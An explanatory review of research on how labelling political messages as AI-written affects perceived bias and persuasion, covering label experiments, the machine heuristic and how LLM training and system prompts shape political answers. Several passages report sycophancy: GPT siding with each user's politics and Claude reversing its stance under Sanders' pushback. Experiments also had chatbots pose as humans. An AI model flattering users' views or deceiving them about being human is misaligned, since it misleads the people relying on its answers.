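# How much weight people give to AI systems presented as independent political voices

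## What it means for an AI to speak in politics

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to speak in politics. Politicians interview them on camera, voters ask them whom to support, and Albania's government has given one of them, Diella, the title of minister. On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration opened America.gov, a website where a chatbot built on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok answers questions about the federal government. Reporters who asked it about the 2020 election got answers that contradicted President Trump. Kinnard, Rugaber and Weissert (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* that while he was still speaking at the launch, the site began replying that it could not answer "political questions".

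A political statement may carry more or less weight when its audience believes that an AI made it. A viewer who hears a Democratic senator say that Joe Biden won can attribute the remark to party loyalty. A chatbot belongs to no party, and this one had contradicted Trump, whose administration had just launched it. That might make its answer more convincing. People might equally suspect the companies behind the models, or ignore the answer because the chatbot is inconsistent. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that by the next morning the site was telling some users that Biden had won and refusing to answer others. To test how believing that an AI is speaking affects an audience, researchers vary the source label, which is what they tell people, truthfully or not, about who wrote or spoke a message.

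### Why the speaker matters

Psychologists were varying the stated source of a message long before chatbots existed. Carl Hovland, who studied how US Army films affected soldiers, continued the work at Yale after the Second World War. According to an eCampusOntario textbook, it grew there into a general account of persuasion in terms of who says what to whom. Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley argued in 1953 that a speaker's credibility has two parts: expertise, which is whether the speaker is in a position to know the truth, and trustworthiness, which is whether the speaker is willing to tell it. A lobbyist with plenty of expertise may therefore persuade nobody if listeners doubt the lobbyist's honesty.

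Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, showed how to separate the effect of who is speaking from the effect of what is said. They gave Yale history students a booklet of four articles on topics of the day and varied the source named at the end of each. The same article on whether a practicable atomic submarine could yet be built named the physicist Robert Oppenheimer as its source in some booklets and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* in others. Oppenheimer was rated trustworthy by 94% of the students and *Pravda* by 1%.

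When the articles carried credible names, opinion moved towards the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases (students who moved towards it minus those who moved away), compared with 6.6% under less credible names. Students learned about as much either way, getting an average of 3.36 of four factual questions right in one condition and 3.26 in the other, so the names evidently affected how willing they were to accept the articles' conclusions.

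The main analysis rests on only 61 students, and the source's effect varied widely by topic. Oppenheimer shifted opinion by 36 points and *Pravda* by none, while on the future of cinemas a gossip columnist did slightly better than *Fortune* magazine. Scepticism about the untrustworthy sources faded over the following four weeks, apparently because students remembered the argument but stopped connecting it with its source. An experiment that measures opinion five minutes after a message may therefore capture a label's effect when it is strongest.

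Few people have time to study a ballot measure. In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins argued that voters can often decide without doing so by relying on someone who knows more. This is reasonable if the voter believes that the speaker knows the subject and has no reason to mislead, either because the two want the same things or because the speaker would suffer for lying. On this account, a speaker with no stake in the result looks like a good source of advice.

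In an example with invented numbers, a voter thinks candidates A and B are equally likely to do the better job. A party newspaper endorses A 95% of the time whether or not A is better, so its endorsement of A leaves the voter at 50%. A disinterested reviewer picks the better candidate 80% of the time, so if the reviewer endorses A, the voter should be 80% confident in A.

An AI endorsement is a statement, attributed to an AI system, that a candidate, policy or cause deserves support. It can look like advice from an independent reviewer because the system holds no office and is owed no favours. Having nothing to gain removes a reason to discount advice, but a coin has nothing to gain either, and a coin toss is no guide to voting. A reviewer's endorsement is valuable because it depends on the merits of what is being reviewed, and a lack of self-interest doesn't ensure that an AI endorsement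 depends on the merits of the candidates.

An AI system's persuasiveness also depends on what its audience believes about it. Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, notes that people are more open to a source they regard as knowledgeable and free of personal interests, and asks whether AI might therefore persuade where politicians and pundits fail. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that a short warning that ChatGPT was biased against the reader's own party cut its persuasive effect by 28%.

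### How a model produces a political statement

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. In the first stage of training, the developer has the model predict text from an enormous collection and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, to improve the predictions. Any political views in that text can affect what the model later writes.

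In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) measured the political content of the training data for three fairly small models whose data are public. Only about 5% of the documents from the first stage of training leaned clearly left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, including those from later training, by ratios from 1.66 to 6.29. The researchers then compared positions in the data with those in the models' answers across eight policy areas, such as migration and the welfare state, and found an average correlation of 0.88. Each correlation is based on only eight points, and none proves that changing the data would change the answers. Still, in the one model family for which every training stage could be inspected, the political leaning was already present before the later training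 began.

That later training turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives the example of a model that has completed only the first stage and, when given "What is the capital of France?", may well continue with another question about Germany. Developers train it on examples of questions paired with good answers until it replies "Paris". They then have people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and train it towards the kind that people rank highly. For political questions, somebody has to write down what a good answer is, including whether the model should take a side on abortion and which questions count as settled. The people doing the ranking also use their own judgement, and they tend to like answers that agree with them. This is one origin of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user or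 yield to pressure regardless of the merits.

The operator of the chatbot then writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins and that the audience usually never sees. It takes precedence over what the user types, and the operator can rewrite it in minutes. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, trace how xAI edited Grok's system prompt several times within one week of July 2025. The company deleted a line encouraging politically incorrect claims, restored a version of it three days later, and then added that responses "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. Grok was therefore following its owner's instructions even when it answered independently of its owner's stated beliefs. Operators can also add filters that block a question before it reaches the model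 or alter the answer afterwards.

The person asking also influences the answer, often unintentionally. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gives an example in which a model answers no to one paraphrase of a request and yes to another. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 contested issues, then reversed the question, added arguments and translated it. The stance stayed the same throughout in 118 of 216 combinations of model and issue. Among the rest, translation shifted stances the most, and models tended to favour the country whose language the question was in.

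Who the user appears to be can affect an AI system's answer as much as the wording does. In 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, Timoneda had scripted users reveal a randomly assigned political identity in small talk before asking their question. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT sided with each user, while Google's Gemma didn't take a side. Anthropic's Claude stated a position to strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never to anyone else.

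Finally, a model's answers depend partly on chance. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Ceron and colleagues allowed for this by putting each policy statement to a model in 72 versions and sampling 30 answers to each version, or 2,160 answers per statement. They averaged the results into a score between −1 (always opposed) and 1 (always in favour). A score near zero means that the model swings between agreeing and disagreeing, though anyone who saw a single answer could easily mistake it for a firm conviction.

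"The AI's view" is therefore shorthand for a distribution of answers under chosen conditions:

P(answer | model version, system prompt, question wording, conversation so far)

Changing the prompt, or anything else a model's answer is conditioned on, may change the distribution of its answers, but not necessarily by much. No rewording that Alali and colleagues tried altered any model's stance on whether Palestinians are oppressed, and five of Timoneda's six systems kept the same position on climate change and Nazism for every user. Some apparent changes in stance are also artefacts of measurement. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) traces part of the disagreement between prompting methods to answers that avoid a stance or address a side issue, which do not show that the underlying stance has changed.

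An outsider can learn little from a handful of America.gov's answers. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told Lotz that a question about 2020 might be borderline, so the model could treat it as too political on one occasion and not on another by chance. The two underlying models might also differ, or the site might be serving stored answers. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance was possible but said the site's rules could also be steering answers towards what the president wants. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without seeing those rules.

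### Generator, named speaker and publisher

In July 2026 Bill Oliver, a legislator in New Brunswick, Canada, was partway through a speech about advocacy offices when he read out "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section", a chatbot's note to whoever had asked for the draft. He carried on with the speech, according to Beschizza (2026) in *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*.

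A chatbot generated those words, but Oliver delivered them to the chamber and put them before the public. When people talk about "AI speaking in politics", they often conflate three roles. The generator is whoever or whatever composed the words. The named speaker is the one the audience attributes them to. The publisher is the person or organisation that decided the public should see them.

On America.gov, the generator is Gemini or Grok, the answers carry the authority of the federal government, and the administration is the publisher. The roles were divided differently when Senator Bernie Sanders posted a nine-minute interview with Claude in March 2026. Claude was both the generator and the named speaker, and Sanders was the publisher. According to IBTimes UK, Claude reversed its position after Sanders pushed back. Experimenters can separate the roles deliberately. In Goel's study, every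 participant talked to ChatGPT, but some believed they were talking to a human expert and others to a layperson.

A source label names only the speaker. It can be false, and even an accurate label leaves out the publisher, who may have had many answers to choose from. If a hypothetical model endorses a certain bill in 10% of its answers, a campaigner who asks 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one endorsement (1 − 0.9²⁰) and can post only that one. Labeling the clip "Claude" or "ChatGPT" would be accurate, but the clip would still mislead viewers about how the model usually answers.

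### Measuring the speaker's contribution

A little notation keeps the speaker's contribution apart from that of the words. Let Y(m, s) be the average opinion of people who have received message m with source label s, on a scale where higher numbers mean more agreement with the message. Then:

- **Source effect** = Y(m, AI) − Y(m, human)
- **Message effect** = Y(m, s) − Y(no message)

A person can read an article for the first time only once, so researchers randomly assign people to different conditions and compare the averages.

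In an invented example, people rate their support for free bus travel from 0 to 100. Those who read nothing average 40. Those who read an article in favour average 52, whether it names a human or an AI as its author. The message effect is therefore 12 points under either label, and the source effect is zero. A newspaper could truthfully report that an article presented as the work of an AI had raised support by 12 points, and many readers would wrongly conclude that people defer to machines, when the increase came from the article's content and not from deference to its author.

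A study that compares only the AI-labelled article with no article cannot detect the mistake, because its 12 points are a sum:

Y(m, AI) − Y(no message) = [Y(m, human) − Y(no message)] + [Y(m, AI) − Y(m, human)] = 12 + 0

To measure the effect of the source, a study has to show people the same text under an AI label and a human label. If it instead compares an AI's article under an AI label with a person's article under a human label, any difference could come from the text or the label. The result also depends on which human the AI is compared with. People might give an AI less weight than a respected economist and more than a politician from the opposing party, and both differences would be source effects.

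A label can shift more than opinion. Hovland and Weiss also asked their students whether each author had been fair and whether the facts justified the conclusion. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the students gave harsher ratings when the same text was attributed to the less credible source. Researchers can apply the same subtraction to perceived neutrality, which is how far an audience believes that a speaker favours no political side. The result may differ from the one for opinion. Readers of the bus article might find the AI much less partisan than the other author and still end up at 52.

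## Why a message can seem less biased when it is attributed to AI

Readers may find an article on free bus travel fairer if they are told that an AI, rather than a person, wrote it. The attribution adds no information about buses, so the difference must come from something they already believed about machines. The best-known account of that belief is the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people expect machines to be objective, precise and free of motives.

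### The machine heuristic

The idea that machines seem less biased grew out of research on news selection. In 2001 the communication researchers Shyam Sundar and Clifford Nass gave people news stories and varied who had supposedly picked them. People thought the stories were of higher quality when the supposed picker was a computer rather than a human editor, but they found them no more credible and liked them no better. In 2008 Sundar proposed a general rule that people assume a machine picks stories objectively and without any political leaning, as Waddell (2025) recounts in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*.

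When a reader notices a cue, such as a byline, that a message came from a machine, the reader thinks of the stereotype that machines calculate and don't take sides. The reader then applies this stereotype to the message and judges it less biased, perhaps without reading the text any more closely.

Any of these steps can fail, and Waddell measured each one in an experiment with 820 Americans in July 2023. Participants read a weather report or a stock-market report under the byline "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Some versions gave only the numbers, while others added a political interpretation, either calling the high temperatures evidence of climate change or crediting President Biden's policies for the market's rise.

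About 98% of readers could recall whether a person or an algorithm wrote the article if the instructions had told them beforehand, but no more than 53% could otherwise. Waddell's participants also tended to disagree that news written by an algorithm must be objective and free of bias, averaging 2.89 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7. Seeing the algorithm's byline did not significantly raise their agreement. They rated the article 3.11 for bias under the algorithm's name and 3.22 under the reporter's, a difference that could easily be chance. Waddell had expected a larger effect for the political versions of the article but did not find one.

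An average of 2.89 is consistent with a minority believing that machines are objective, and the machine heuristic may work on them much as Sundar described. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short factual claim attributed to either a human journalist or an AI news bot. The label made no overall difference to ratings of bias, objectivity or accuracy. In a follow-up analysis, only people who strongly endorsed the machine heuristic distinguished between the two sources. Distrust of other people may partly explain why someone endorses it strongly. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?* (2024), which is about online content moderation, reports that users who distrust other humans tend to be more positive about machines.

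The stereotype isn't entirely positive. *Machine heuristic* (2024), which developed a questionnaire to measure the shortcut, identifies six groups of labels for machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. A reader may trust a machine's article on abortion if "fair" comes to mind first, but expect it to miss the point if "rigid" does.

### Social responses and algorithm aversion

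The machine heuristic depends on people treating a machine as a different kind of source from a person. But Nass and other researchers had argued since the 1990s that people often respond to computers as social actors, carrying over habits they learned with other people. Taken strictly, this view implies that a chatbot arguing against someone's politics should meet about as much resistance as a person would.

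*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) sets out the idea that people respond socially to machines, but less strongly than to other people. An argument from another person can provoke reactance, the resistance people feel when their freedom to decide seems threatened, and conceding the argument can mean losing face. If a chatbot provokes less reactance or less worry about losing face, people could be more open to what it says without believing that it is objective. Researchers who want to know why an AI label helped therefore have to measure these feelings separately from perceived neutrality.

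Other findings suggest that attributing a message to AI should make people receive it less favourably. People often avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperform humans. This algorithm aversion varies with the subject. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* (Chang, Cai and Zhao, 2025) cites work by Longoni and Cian in which people thought AI more competent for practical decisions but preferred human recommendations when choosing something for enjoyment. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 survey by Sun, Hu and Wu in which 73.7% of respondents preferred human journalists for current affairs and politics, and 31.2% preferred them for sport.

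Political arguments usually mix calculations with value judgments. Readers might well prefer a machine's estimate of what free buses would cost, but a machine's reputation for precision may not matter much when the question is whether the city ought to pay.

### The same unwelcome argument from an AI and from a person

The most direct evidence that an AI label makes an opposing argument seem fairer comes from *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025), published in *Scientific Reports*. The researchers ran four preregistered studies (they committed to a plan before collecting the data) with a little over 2,000 participants in all. Every participant read a message that argued against what they already believed. Someone in favour of vaccination, for instance, read a case against it. The researchers kept the words the same and varied only the source label.

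The first two studies used a message about universal healthcare. In one, participants believed that the message came from either ChatGPT or another participant. In the other, the human source was an expert on the topic. Participants then rated how biased and how informative the source was, and how strong its intent to persuade them seemed.

| Human comparison | Source label | Bias | Informativeness | Persuasive intent |
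|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | ChatGPT | 4.14 | 6.16 | 5.17 |
| | Participant | 4.64 | 5.30 | 5.59 |
| An expert | ChatGPT | 4.21 | 6.35 | 5.26 |
| | Expert | 5.06 | 5.82 | 6.54 |

All six differences favour ChatGPT and are statistically significant. People thought ChatGPT more informative than an expert credited with exactly the same words. That is hard to explain by a perceived lack of motives alone, so they evidently also thought ChatGPT knew a great deal. They did not think it indifferent to the outcome, since its score for persuasive intent was only 0.42 below that of a fellow participant.

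The third study compared messages about vaccination from Bard, then the name of Google's chatbot, and a social media influencer. Participants again thought the AI was less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them. They also said they felt more receptive to the opposing position, more willing to share the message and more inclined to look for more information. A statistical analysis linked these differences to the three perceptions. It can't show that the perceptions came first, since a person who finds an argument appealing for some other reason may then describe its source as unbiased.

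In the fourth study, on gun control, participants read a message attributed either to PaLM 2, a Google language model, or to an advocacy group. They were again more receptive to the AI and more willing to share its message. Those who saw the AI label also felt warmer towards people on the other side, rating them 40.52 on a "feeling thermometer", compared with 36.03 among those who saw the advocacy group's name. The difference was statistically significant but small. Nobody read the message without a label, so the AI label may have warmed people to their opponents, or the advocacy group's name may have cooled them.

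Tormala told Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, that when someone from the other side tries to convince us, we tend to assume that the person is uninformed, biased and out to win, so we dismiss the argument. On this account, the AI benefits largely from not being an opponent.

### Earlier experiments on news and fact-checks

Partisans on both sides of an issue tend to see the same news report as biased against them, which is called the hostile media effect. Because some of this perceived bias comes from readers' suspicions about the journalist, researchers hoped that removing the journalist would reduce it.

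Several experiments in Waddell's review suggest that a message can seem less biased when it is attributed to AI. Cloudy, Banks and Bowman found in 2023 that readers saw less hostile bias in a story about abortion when it had a machine byline, because they thought the source was less biased. Liu and Wei found in 2019 that a machine byline made news on subjects including refugees and universal healthcare seem more objective, though readers thought the machine had less expertise. Waddell found in 2019 that a joint byline for a person and an algorithm made a story on fiscal politics seem less biased, but only to strong conservatives.

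Many other studies found no benefit. Two 2018 studies by Waddell found that a machine byline made news less credible, and Graefe and Bohlken pooled 12 experiments in 2020 and found no overall difference in credibility. The software was also very different from a modern chatbot. Newsrooms mostly used it to insert share prices or sports results into standard sentences, which left little room for political opinion. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (Hong, Chang and Tewksbury, 2024) found that people thought AI journalists were less biased than human ones but still trusted the humans more.

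Fact-checks are a harder test because ruling a claim false usually helps one side. Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang (2023) showed Democrats and Republicans (645 people, according to the Institute for Public Relations) a simulated Facebook post containing misinformation about one of the parties, followed by a correction attributed to human experts, an AI, a crowd of users, or experts working with an AI. According to a summary by the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, *Using Alternative Sources to Decrease Partisan Biases in the Fact-Checking Process*, participants found a correction less credible when it cleared the other party of a false charge. This partisan gap was smaller when the correction was attributed to an AI or a crowd than when it was attributed to human experts.

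Human experts were still the most trusted source overall, and the crowd was the least trusted. A source can have a small partisan gap and still be trusted less, because the gap is only the difference between the two parties' ratings. Suppose one party's supporters rate an expert's correction 6 out of 7 and the other's rate it 4, while both rate the crowd's correction 3. The crowd's correction has no partisan gap, but both parties rate it lower than the expert's.

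In *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?* (2023), the same three researchers reported a similar reduction in partisan reasoning with AI-labelled fact-checks about COVID-19. Across three experiments with 3,978 people, Chae and Tewksbury's *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (2024) found that knowing about an AI's role made fact-checks seem less politically biased to Republicans, but only in some cases. Together with Waddell's result on strong conservatives, this suggests AI might help most with the people who trust journalists and fact-checkers least.

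*AI fact-checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026), a more recent report from the University of Colorado Boulder, suggests the opposite. In two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain, AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and relied more on the outlet's reputation. Jason Thatcher, one of the researchers, suggested that conservatives find humans familiar and predictable, while progressives may trust the technology.

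The two patterns may not conflict, because Chae and Tewksbury measured how biased a fact-check looked, while the later study measured whether people believed the post. A Republican could consider an AI's verdict impartial and still decide whether to believe the post by the outlet's name. But dividing 370 people by politics, type of fact-checker and reputation of source leaves small groups, and neither finding is enough to support a theory of conservative psychology.

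Prior beliefs also affect how people respond to an automated verdict. Amaddio, Goebel and colleagues (2026), in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, gave participants a false claim that a fall in gun ownership had given Kentucky its lowest violent crime rate in 50 years. They then received an automated fact-checker's verdict that gun ownership hadn't changed. Across two studies with 1,372 people, supporters of gun control were more inclined to keep believing the claim. They were told that a non-partisan group had funded the system, so they had little reason to suspect its backers.

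In the second study, the researchers described the system as either 67% or 97% accurate, and prior beliefs had less influence when the stated accuracy was 97%. The experiment had no human fact-checker for comparison, so it can't show whether people would have accepted a person's correction more readily. The results suggest that an automated source needs a reputation for accuracy as well as neutrality.

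### When an AI label makes news less credible

Longoni, Fradkin and colleagues (2022) stated their finding in their paper's title, *News from Generative Artificial Intelligence Is Believed Less*. Morosoli and colleagues later used a 2×2 design to test whether the topic of the news matters. They showed Dutch participants a headline about either a rise in immigration or a private donation to the national museum, labelled as written by either a human journalist or AI. After exclusions, they analysed answers from 207 people.

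The AI label reduced the source's credibility about equally for both topics, accounting for roughly 3.5% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained. It did not make people feel more manipulated. It made them less willing to share the headline only when the subject was immigration. The researchers thought people might fear embarrassment if the story turned out to be wrong.

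However, many participants hadn't registered the label. Based on the percentages that Morosoli and colleagues report, only about 44% of those shown the AI label correctly answered that a human had not written the article, and about 37% of those shown the human label correctly answered that a human had. The effect may be larger among people who noticed the label than the average suggests, but the estimate is rough because the sample is small.

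*Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment in a setting closer to a social media feed. Each of 2,011 Americans saw five pairs of invented Facebook posts. From each pair, half the participants chose the post they found more trustworthy, and the other half chose the one they would rather read. The posts varied in several ways at once, including the outlet (Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a made-up "AI News"), the author and the slant of the headline. The same headline could appear under a human or an AI byline.

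Participants picked a post as more trustworthy 64% of the time when it came from an outlet on their own side, 41% when it came from "AI News" and 40% when it came from an outlet on the opposing side. When they chose what to read, the figures were 58%, 45% and 42%. The pattern was much the same for abortion and immigration as for less divisive subjects, and it held even among people who said they trusted AI in general.

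"AI News" was an unknown outlet competing with famous ones. The results for individual authors are more informative, because an AI byline could also appear on a post from Fox or MSNBC. Compared with an AI byline, a human byline raised a post's chance of being judged more trustworthy by 11 percentage points. People also preferred posts with no byline to those with an AI one, so the AI byline itself put them off.

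### Which human the AI is compared with

Lu and colleagues found that an AI seemed less biased than a person, while Zoizner and colleagues found that people trusted AI no more than news from the opposing side. The findings differ partly because bias and trustworthiness are different things. The measured effect of attributing a message to AI can also change with the human source chosen for comparison, even if people's opinion of the AI stays the same.

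In Lu and colleagues' first two studies, ChatGPT's advantage over the human source was larger when the human was an expert than when the human was a fellow participant. ChatGPT's bias score was 4.14 against the fellow participant's 4.64, and 4.21 against the expert's 5.06. The gap therefore grew from 0.50 to 0.85, although ChatGPT's own score hardly changed. For persuasive intent, the gap tripled from 0.42 to 1.28. The two studies used separate samples, so the comparison between them is only suggestive, but it seems that people can see an expert who argues against their views as having a cause to promote.

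The other human sources in these studies were an influencer and an advocacy group. Influencers often make money from their audience's attention, and an advocacy group exists to change people's minds. An AI that seems more neutral than either might still seem much less neutral than a judge or a public broadcaster. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* makes a related point about health, where a government authority may start with institutional credibility that an AI lacks.

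Ballot and colleagues compared AI with humans whose interests were less obvious and found the opposite. Their final sample was 554 people in Britain and the United States who held negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. In the two relevant conditions, participants debated that theory with Anthropic's Claude over three rounds. Some knew they were talking to an AI. Others believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make this more believable.

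People who thought they were talking to a person rated their partner as more neutral than people who knew they were talking to an AI did, by about half a standard deviation. They also felt less threat to their freedom and self-image, contrary to the idea that machines provoke weaker social resistance. There was still some sign of the machine heuristic among those who knew they were talking to an AI, since the people who most trusted AI to discuss their beliefs also found it the most neutral. But there were too few of them, or their trust was too weak, for the AI to be rated more neutral overall.

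Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the AI seemed unusually partial or the three humans unusually impartial. They excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, so those who remained in the human-label condition may have been more trusting. They also had Claude's answers rewritten in a human style under both labels, and blunt, informal prose may seem odder from a chatbot than from a student.

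The date of a study may matter too. Ballot and colleagues suggest that bad experiences with chatbots and critical news coverage have made people warier of them since the earlier studies. That is plausible, but Waddell found no advantage for a machine in 2023, so changing attitudes can't fully explain the results. To separate these explanations, researchers could test the same message every year under an AI label, several human labels and no label. This would work much better than another comparison between one chatbot and one stranger.

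### Feeling receptive and changing one's mind

Lu and colleagues measured receptiveness by asking people how open they felt to the opposing position. People can feel open to a position, or think its author is fair, without adopting it. The researchers call their evidence on attitude change preliminary. They have stronger evidence about what people thought of the source and what people said they would be willing to do.

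People often find one source more credible than another without being more influenced by it. Chang and colleagues gave smokers messages about the dangers of smoking, all written by ChatGPT, and credited them either to AI or to a coalition of experts and creative writers. The smokers found the experts more credible, but the label made no difference to how risky they thought smoking was or to their intention to quit. The same can be true of political messages. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports no significant difference in persuasion between AI and human labels.

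An AI label could make an argument more welcome to those who read it but still leave it with few readers. Participants in Lu and colleagues' studies were given the opposing argument as part of the task. Zoizner and colleagues let people choose between posts, as they would on social media, and found no statistically significant difference between how often they chose "AI News" and how often they chose news from the other side (the gap was 3 percentage points).

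Lu suggested to Walsh that social media companies might reduce polarisation a little by attributing balanced information to AI, so that users would consider opposing views less defensively. Tormala pointed out that the research does not show whether the information is accurate. The arguments that participants received more openly from an AI included one against vaccination.

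## Whether the AI label changes what people believe

Since 2024 several teams have varied only the label on a message or chatbot and measured what people then believed. Most found that the AI label made little or no difference. In the two experiments where a label clearly mattered, the human label was more persuasive.

### One policy message under three labels

For *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues gave 1,601 Americans a short text in July 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written each text to support a policy on geoengineering, drug imports, pay for college athletes or the liability of social media platforms. The researchers told some participants that an "expert AI model" had generated the text, told others that a "policy expert" had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

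Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. It rose 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human one (95% confidence interval −2.89 to 0.80), a gap that could easily be due to chance. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points. The labels also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the text was or whether they would share it.

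In this study, 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, so the null result probably wasn't caused by people ignoring the labels, as many of Morosoli and colleagues' Dutch participants apparently did. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded the 86 people who didn't believe their label, the gap between the AI and human labels widened to 1.82 points and came close to statistical significance (p = 0.063).

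So the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of the label. The lower end of the first interval, −2.89, is about 30% of the average shift in opinion, so an AI label could reduce a message's persuasive effect by nearly a third compared with a human expert's name. The researchers chose their sample size to detect a difference of 3 points and acknowledge that they could have missed a smaller one. Older participants reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one, by an estimated 3.13 points.

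Some of the design choices also made a null result more likely. The researchers needed participants who were open to persuasion, so they picked policies that few people argue about, such as drug imports. A reputation for neutrality presumably matters more on an issue like abortion. According to the preprint of *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, they also had GPT-4o use evidence and expert endorsements. Readers who distrusted the AI could therefore still trust the human experts it cited.

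### Conversations with a supposed human

In studies of conversations, researchers keep the model and its instructions the same and vary only what participants believe about who they are talking to. The words can't be identical for everyone, because a chatbot responds to what each person types.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) did this with a much more divisive subject. Anthropic's Claude argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. It introduced itself to some participants as an AI and to others as a human. Compared with an unrelated video, the conversations raised support for such policies by 0.363 points on a five-point scale.

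The difference between the two versions of Claude was 0.00 points immediately afterwards and 0.018 points five weeks later. The first estimate has a margin of error of about 0.065 points, or 18% of the effect of the conversation. It therefore rules out a large source effect more firmly than the result on drug imports and college athletes does. However, the comparison depends on participants having believed the version that called itself human, and some may have found its quick, fluent replies suspicious.

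Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked a similar question about beliefs that people supposedly keep regardless of the evidence. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another claim that most experts would reject. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. Half the participants thought they were talking to an AI and half to an "expert", and the researchers also varied whether the chatbot wrote in a human-like style.

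Confidence in the belief fell by 10 points out of 100 among the 506 people who named a conspiracy theory, and by 5 points among the 449 who named another sort of dubious belief. Neither the label nor the writing style made a significant difference. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor of about 518,000 in favour of no effect. This is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because they compared a simple model with one that added the label, the style and all their interactions at once. A Bayes factor can strongly favour the simple model over one with that many unnecessary terms, even if one of the terms has a small effect.

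The human label was also rather vague, since an "expert" doesn't have to be a person. In comments at the end, 45% of those in the expert condition showed that they thought their partner was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Leaving out those who suspected an AI did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert condition than the AI one (47.5% against 42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

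*Artificial Influence?*, by Goel and colleagues, used more informative labels. Its 1,690 participants each held at least one false or unsupported belief, such as that there was widespread fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Those in the treatment groups talked to ChatGPT for up to five rounds. Depending on their group, they thought they were talking to ChatGPT, an expert on the topic, or a fellow survey respondent who disagreed with them.

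People became less certain of their beliefs under all three labels, and 29% switched to the accurate alternative. The expert label reduced certainty significantly more than the fellow respondent label did, but the ChatGPT label did not. The firmer finding is therefore that ChatGPT had no clear advantage over a fellow respondent who disagreed. Goel describes the results as a preference for human experts, but these comparisons don't establish that the expert label was more effective than the ChatGPT label, because the difference between those two may not be significant.

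If the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are objective, explains why people accept an AI's arguments, the ChatGPT label should have worked best on those who hold that belief most strongly. Goel and colleagues found no sign that it did. The conversations also did not shift Republicans' beliefs about the causes of climate change or the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, where a messenger from outside politics might have been especially useful.

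### When the human label did better

Ballot and colleagues followed nearly the same procedure as Boissin's team and expected the AI label to help. Alongside the debates about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, they had a control group talk to an AI about the fire department. If a drop in confidence in the theory counts as agreement with the message, the two message effects, in points out of 100, were:

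- Y(m, human) − Y(unrelated chat) = 13.76
- Y(m, AI) − Y(unrelated chat) = 7.88

Subtracting the first from the second removes the unrelated chat and leaves the source effect:

Y(m, AI) − Y(m, human) = 7.88 − 13.76 = −5.88

The 95% confidence interval runs from −9.17 to −2.58. Claude still persuaded people who knew it was an AI, but its effect on them was 43% smaller than on people who thought it was human. A cruder measure is the share of people who had fallen below the midpoint of the scale, from belief into doubt, after the debate. That share was 18% in the human-label group and 12% in the AI-label group, a difference that could be due to chance.

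Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, which may be why they were more persuaded. In Ballot and colleagues' statistical model, perceived neutrality accounts for 3.86 of the 5.88 points. But participants rated their partner's neutrality only after the debate, so they may have changed their minds before they came to see their partner as more neutral.

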